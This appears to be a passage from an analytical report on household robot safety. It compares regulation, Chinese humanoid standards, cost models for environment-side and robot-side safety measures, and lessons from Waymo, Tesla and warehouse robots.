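American law mostly relies on manufacturers to make a consumer product safe and on regulators to act if it isn't. A company can sell a household robot without safety approval from the Consumer Product Safety Commission, but it must report a defect that could create a substantial hazard. The commission can seek a recall, as it did with the LawnBott mowers whose blades kept turning. It can also write a mandatory standard, but it has to rely on a voluntary one if that would reduce the risk adequately and most manufacturers are likely to follow it.

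Most voluntary standards work on robots concerns workplaces. Robot Today describes TR R15.108, a voluntary technical report on analysing the hazards of legged and balancing robots, as interim guidance until ISO finishes its own standard. A manufacturer of home robots could use it to analyse falls, but not to assess whether a robot recognises bleach as hazardous.

A stricter American rule on robots addresses national security rather than injuries. In July 2026, the Federal Communications Commission added foreign-made advanced robots to its list of unacceptable national-security risks, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Les restrictions de la FCC sur les robots pourraient accélérer le passage* (2026). New models of these robots can't get the authorisation generally required to import or sell them. The rule covers mobile robots, including humanoids, that can collect detailed information about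 their surroundings. Robots also need this information to avoid a toddler, but the commission is concerned about who might receive it.

### China's humanoid standards

China has gone furthest in writing standards specifically for humanoids. In February 2026, its industry ministry introduced a framework with five levels of robot intelligence, Robot Today reports. In August, the ministry proposed writing at least 100 key standards by 2028, in areas including testing and safety governance, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). 家电网's *首批人形机器人领域国家标准发布* (2026) reported in October that the market regulator had approved the first six national standards for humanoids.

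Those six take effect on 1 April 2027. They cover a general framework, perception, planning, motion, handling objects and a simulated test platform. 北京日报's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比* (2026), based on an interview with one of the drafters, gives some of the thresholds:

- a suggested top speed of 0.5 metres per second when a robot is close to people
- at least 95% accuracy in extracting and combining information
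- at least 90% success in grasping rigid objects with one arm, and 85% for soft or fragile ones

The speed limit is a restriction on the robot itself. It is slightly below the limit for the 30 kg robot in the earlier example bumping an adult's chest, but almost four times the limit for bumping an adult's face. The article calls it both a suggestion and a safety "red line", so it is unclear how strictly it will apply.

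The Chinese standards are unusual because their other thresholds test the robot's abilities, but these thresholds measure whether the robot is useful, not whether it is safe. The drafter, E Lei, describes the figures as minimums. A 10% failure rate may be tolerable when a robot is picking up plastic tubs, but not when it is picking up knives. The 95% figure would be far too low for detecting people, though it isn't specifically about that.

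China's framework gives a robot an intelligence level that applies wherever it works, whereas under ISO 10218 each application is assessed separately. The Chinese approach is more practical for homes, where nobody will assess every chore, but a robot with a high level could still be unsafe with a particular object or child.

### Which approach the rules favour

The rules for home robots favour measures built into the robot's body and conventional safety functions, such as a monitored speed limit or a certified stop. They put much less weight on arranging the surroundings than factory rules do, and no international standard provides a way to count a robot's good judgement towards meeting safety requirements.

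This preference is partly deliberate. ISO ranks inherently safe design first, and the draft for service robots places its requirements on manufacturers and suppliers. They can build in a soft arm and test it before the robot leaves the factory, but they can't control whether a family shuts the kitchen door.

Standards seem to neglect perception largely because it is hard to test. An engineer can measure the force of a robot's arm in an afternoon, but showing that a learned detector rarely misses people could take millions of hours. Research has a similar imbalance. Most of the 121 studies reviewed in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) concentrate on physical safety, while fewer address standards. The EU's rules on safety components that learn suggest that lawmakers are willing to accept them if someone independent can check them.

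As a result, the hazards that depend most on the robot's understanding, such as the tub on the hot hob, get the least scrutiny before sale. To change that, standards bodies would need staged household accidents with dummies and real appliances, a pass mark, and a supply of scenarios that manufacturers hadn't used to train their robots.

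## Which strategy still works as robots spread to more homes and tasks?

No safety measure scales well in every respect. Adapting homes for robots gets more expensive as the number of homes grows, limits on the robot's body help less as the chores get more dangerous, and nobody has shown that a robot's judgement is reliable enough to replace either. Experience with driverless cars and warehouse vehicles suggests that companies remove external constraints slowly and sometimes have to restore them.

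### More homes, more chores, more years

Robots can spread to more homes, take on more kinds of chores, or run longer without anyone maintaining their safety measures. A safety measure can work well under one of these changes and badly under another.

| Kind of measure | More homes | More kinds of chore | More years without upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment-side | Poor: someone has to fit out each home | Good for a closed door, poor for precautions against one hazard | Poor: batteries die and habits lapse |
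| Body-side | Good: every robot leaves the factory with the same limits | Poor for blades, heat and heavy loads | Fairly good, though padding and brakes wear |
| Agent-side | Cheap to copy, but errors may differ in each home | Potentially the best, but unproven | Mixed: software doesn't wear out, but lenses get dirty and support may end |

A closed door works during any chore, so its main weakness is that it becomes less reliable over time. If 10% of the working door sensors fail each year and nobody replaces them, only 59% still work after five years (0.9⁵). A robot that won't start without a signal from its sensor makes the failure obvious, but it also gives the owner a reason to bypass the sensor.

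### When does a better model become cheaper?

Fitting out a home costs about the same each time, while improving a model costs a lot once and the result is almost free to copy. The two cost the same when the number of homes is

N = (D + u × T) / (F + m × T − s)

- D is the one-off cost of improving and testing the model.
- u is the yearly cost of retesting it after updates.
- F is the cost of fitting out one home, and m the yearly cost of maintaining the fittings.
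- s is the cost of any extra sensors and computing that each robot needs to run the better model.
- T is the number of years.

These invented figures compare costs over five years. Improving the model costs $200 million and retesting it costs $40 million a year, for a total of $400 million. An installer charges $400 to fit cameras and a cut-off switch for the hob, and maintenance costs $100 a year, for a total of $900. A door sensor that the owner sticks on costs $30, plus $10 a year for batteries, for a total of $80.

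| What the home needs | Break-even with no extra hardware | Break-even with $300 of extra hardware per robot |
|---|---|---|
| Full fit-out, $900 | 444,000 homes | 667,000 homes |
| Door sensor, $80 | 5 million homes | Never |

The door sensor is always the better choice in the last column because it costs less than the extra hardware. If the $400 million were spread over only 38,000 homes, about the number of humanoids shipped in the first nine months of 2026, it would come to about $10,500 per home, more than half the price of a NEO.

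The two options don't give the same protection, although the model assumes they do. A door sensor, for example, can't stop a robot from putting a plastic tub on a hot hob. The model also assumes that $400 million is enough to make the robot's judgement reliable, but nobody knows whether it is.

The manufacturer pays for the model, while the family pays for the fittings and has to put up with them. A manufacturer could therefore save money by telling owners to shut the kitchen door, even where a better model would cost less overall. But manufacturers will improve their models anyway to sell robots that do more chores, and some of that work may also make the robots safer.

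### Faults that reach every robot

The cost model's most serious omission is that robots running the same software share its faults, so a bad update can endanger every family on the same day. Waymo, an American robotaxi company, recalled almost 4,000 cars in June 2026 because their software could not recognise freeway construction zones and ramp closures. Every recalled car had the defect, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026). In November the company recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles after some had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals, according to Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

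Releasing updates gradually limits the damage from a faulty one. Suppose an update injures one person a day for every 10,000 robots, and the manufacturer takes three days to notice. If a million robots have the update, it injures 300 people. If the manufacturer tries it on 10,000 robots first, it injures three, although the manufacturer may need longer than three days to spot a pattern in so few injuries.

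### A thousand times more robots

The number of injuries depends on the size of the fleet as well as on the robot:

injuries per year = robots × hours per robot per year × injuries per robot-hour

A pilot of 1,000 robots, each working four hours a day, would total 1.46 million robot-hours a year. At one injury per 1.46 million robot-hours, the pilot would injure one person a year, and a million robots working the same hours would injure 1,000. If one injury in 500 were fatal, the pilot would probably end without a death, while the larger fleet would kill about two people a year.

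Safety has to improve as fast as the fleet grows to keep total injuries from rising. If the fleet grows tenfold each year and the injury rate per robot halves, then after three years there are 125 times as many injuries per year, even though each robot is eight times safer. Enrico (2026) reports a similar pattern in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles*. Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as its fleet grew, although the rate per mile fell. Most of the crashes were minor.

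As more homes buy the robot, total injuries rise, but the risk to each family stays the same, in this example at one injury per 1,000 homes a year. However, people in a pilot have usually volunteered, while a mass product also reaches visitors and children who haven't. Regulators and hospitals also have to deal with the total number of injuries. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, accepts human drivers as a reasonable starting point for judging robotaxis, but told Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, that companies wanting to expand need cars that are "magnitudes safer".

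### Driverless cars: inside the map and beyond it

Waymo opens up one area at a time. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the company begins with trials on a closed course and then tests in phases on public roads. Through June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the estimated 3.77 for human drivers, and 95% fewer crashes that cause serious injury or death.

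These are Waymo's own figures, but the method is fairly careful. The human estimate excludes freeways and gives more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. It also corrects for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%.

Independent researchers reached a similar conclusion with less data. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from an institute funded by American insurers, covers about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. It finds 81% fewer injury crashes and 68% fewer crashes that people would normally report to the police. Waymo's rate of these police-reportable crashes was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix, 35% below it in San Francisco, and 4% above it in Austin, where the sample was small. A good record in one place is therefore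 only partial evidence about the next, even for a company that prepares each city separately.

Waymo ran into safety problems after it loosened a constraint on its driverless cars by letting them carry passengers on freeways. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that Waymo began these trips in California in November 2025 and eventually allowed them in five of its 13 operating areas. In May 2026, after cars had driven into construction zones, regulators restricted the service and Waymo paused it nationwide. The company made corrections and gradually resumed freeway trips from late July. On 5 November, three cars entered an active construction closure near Burlingame. Six days later, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, and Waymo again paused the trips everywhere.

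Waymo says the November incidents caused no injuries or collisions, so a regulator watching only injury counts would have missed them. The cause was construction closures, which are temporary changes to a familiar place that a map drawn beforehand won't include. Homes change in the same way, such as when a visitor leaves a handbag on the kitchen floor.

Tesla is the obvious comparison because it has long promised a car that can drive itself almost anywhere. In 2025 Elon Musk said its robotaxis would be available to half the American population by the end of that year. By July 2026 they operated in only a handful of cities, often just in the outlying areas, according to The Standard's *Teslas once bullish tone on robotaxis shifts*. By October the service covered mostly small parts of six metropolitan areas, kept to low-speed routes and largely avoided highways, as Lambert (2026) reports in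 *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones*. Tesla plans to let customers' own cars drive unsupervised from the second quarter of 2027, but only inside its robotaxi zones.

Tesla is also building its own maps to fix problems with speed limits, parking and routes, after Musk spent years calling map-dependent driving brittle. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla now says it needs its own maps for FSD*, concludes that Tesla's fleet is now doing the same job as Waymo's. That overstates the similarity a little, since a car that looks up a speed limit may depend on its map much less than one that uses a detailed 3D map to drive. Still, Tesla is moving towards preparing the environment more.

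Tesla's safety record is too short for a useful comparison. Motorhead, a critic of the company, counts 24 crashes in nearly 2 million driverless miles, including one injury crash (*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, 2026). The 24 include minor incidents, so they can't be compared with Waymo's injury rate. One injury crash in 2 million miles is compatible with a true rate from about 0.01 to 2.8 per million, a range that includes Waymo's 0.67. A remote operator was driving in three of the crashes. The fleet is also small, at about 1,000 cars according to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), which opens a review of a petition alleging that the cars speed in active school zones.

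No car can drive itself anywhere yet, as IIHS points out, so the comparison can't show whether such a car would be less safe. But Tesla has kept geographical limits despite a strong commercial reason to drop them, and outside its zones its system still needs a human to supervise it. IIHS warns that the monotony of supervising such systems makes it hard to stay attentive, and that many drivers trust them too much. A parent supervising the dishwasher robot would probably have the same trouble.

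### Warehouses: from floor tape to free roaming

Older driverless warehouse vehicles follow a wire, tape or markers on the floor. Workers can see where a vehicle will go, and if a box is in the way, it stops and waits. Newer vehicles carry a map, choose their own route and steer around the box. Warehouses can then do without the tape, but the vehicles need sensors to slow or stop them when a person steps into their path, so most of the constraint has moved from the floor to the machine.

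The rules changed less than the vehicles did. *Rethinking robotic safety* (Sharif, 2026) notes that ISO 3691-4, the standard for driverless industrial trucks, lists the "autonomous mobile robot" as an example of such a truck.

Some machines stayed behind fences, including Amazon's floor-guided robots, Agility's earlier Digits and many fast factory arms. The first machines to work outside fences, such as Amazon's Proteus, mostly drive and carry, so they can usually stop safely. A home robot that can fall over or hold a knife has more in common with the fenced machines.

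Outside constraints can also return in a new form, as with NVIDIA's fixed cameras, which put sensors back in the building.

### Where the comparison with homes breaks down

Mapping an environment in advance pays off much sooner in a city than in a home. Waymo provides more than half a million rides a week, so it can spread the cost of mapping a street over many trips. A careful survey of one kitchen helps only one family, and it goes out of date when they buy a new table.

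Driving is also a single task with lanes, signals and written rules, whereas a household robot has an open-ended list of chores. Robotaxi companies have to report crashes, but there is no equivalent system for homes. Even the federal crash-reporting system is too weak to continuously monitor a large expansion, according to IIHS's president, David Harkey. Researchers can compare Waymo with human drivers per mile, but nobody has a comparable injury rate per hour for a chore such as unloading a dishwasher.

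Homes are easier than roads in other ways. A two-tonne car at 30 miles per hour has about 180,000 joules of kinetic energy, roughly 700 times what a 30 kg robot can release by falling over. A manufacturer can also restrict chores instead of places. It could begin with laundry and add knives and hot pans only after collecting good evidence, much as Waymo began with surface streets. If something went wrong, it could withdraw knife handling from every robot overnight. These limits take almost no extra work to apply in another home, but they still depend on the robot recognising a knife.

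### Who favours which approach

Engineers who write industrial standards, such as Nelson Shea's group, want someone to assess each application, because the danger depends on the load and the task as well as the robot arm. Their reasoning is hard to dispute, but such assessments would be hard to keep up for a robot that gets a new chore every day.

Robot makers rely more on improving the robot than on constraining the home. Bernt Børnich's company, 1X, gives its robot NEO a soft body and bans it from handling dangerous objects. This approach makes most sense as a starting point, because it protects people while the model is still learning. 1X would have to loosen the ban before NEO could do every chore. Rodney Brooks's objection to full-size walking robots would still hold however capable the model became, because it concerns the energy in their legs.

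Amir Sharif, a founder of the safety-software company 3Laws, rejects the choice between fencing off a robot and making it smarter. He argues that a reprogrammable machine needs a reprogrammable cage, a safety zone in software that grows and shrinks as people and the robot move. He thinks fixed cages become the bottleneck once robots keep changing tasks. He also wants predictable software underneath the AI, so that the robot still behaves safely when its perception fails. This approach suits homes better than physical fences do, though Sharif has a commercial interest in it because his company sells it. Unlike a physical fence, a virtual one can protect a toddler only if the system detects her. Sharif would use several cheap, different sensors instead of expensive certified ones, which helps only if they don't all miss her for the same reason.

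Erikk Cass of iMerit, which supplies data for training AI, thinks a continuous loop in which robots learn from every failure matters most. In *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, Koetsier (2026) reports Cass's view that humanoids are about a decade behind driverless cars in building one. Cass also argues that if a robot has to rely on avoiding a collision at the last moment, something went wrong earlier in its decisions. Waymo's experience supports his case for such a loop but also shows its limits. The company found the construction-zone problem in May, changed its software, and had the same problem in November.

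Academic researchers tend to want more than a better model. Kube and colleagues, who work at Siemens and the University of Wuppertal, found that the robot models they rated did well on a few narrow groups of criteria but did not cover what industry needs. They conclude that progress depends less on isolated benchmark successes than on building safety, speed and reliable perception into systems that others can audit. An AI model helped make the 48,276 judgements, and its scoring was deliberately conservative, so some robot models may be better than their scores. Kim, Chen and colleagues similarly argue for separate safety gates.

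Jae-Seong Lee argues that safety depends on the relationship between people and robots, which challenges the choice between constraining the environment and improving the robot. This argument could matter more over time. Parents who have watched a robot stop for their toddler a hundred times may start leaving the two alone together. If the robot becomes half as likely to hurt the child in each encounter but the parents allow twice as many encounters, the child is no safer than before.
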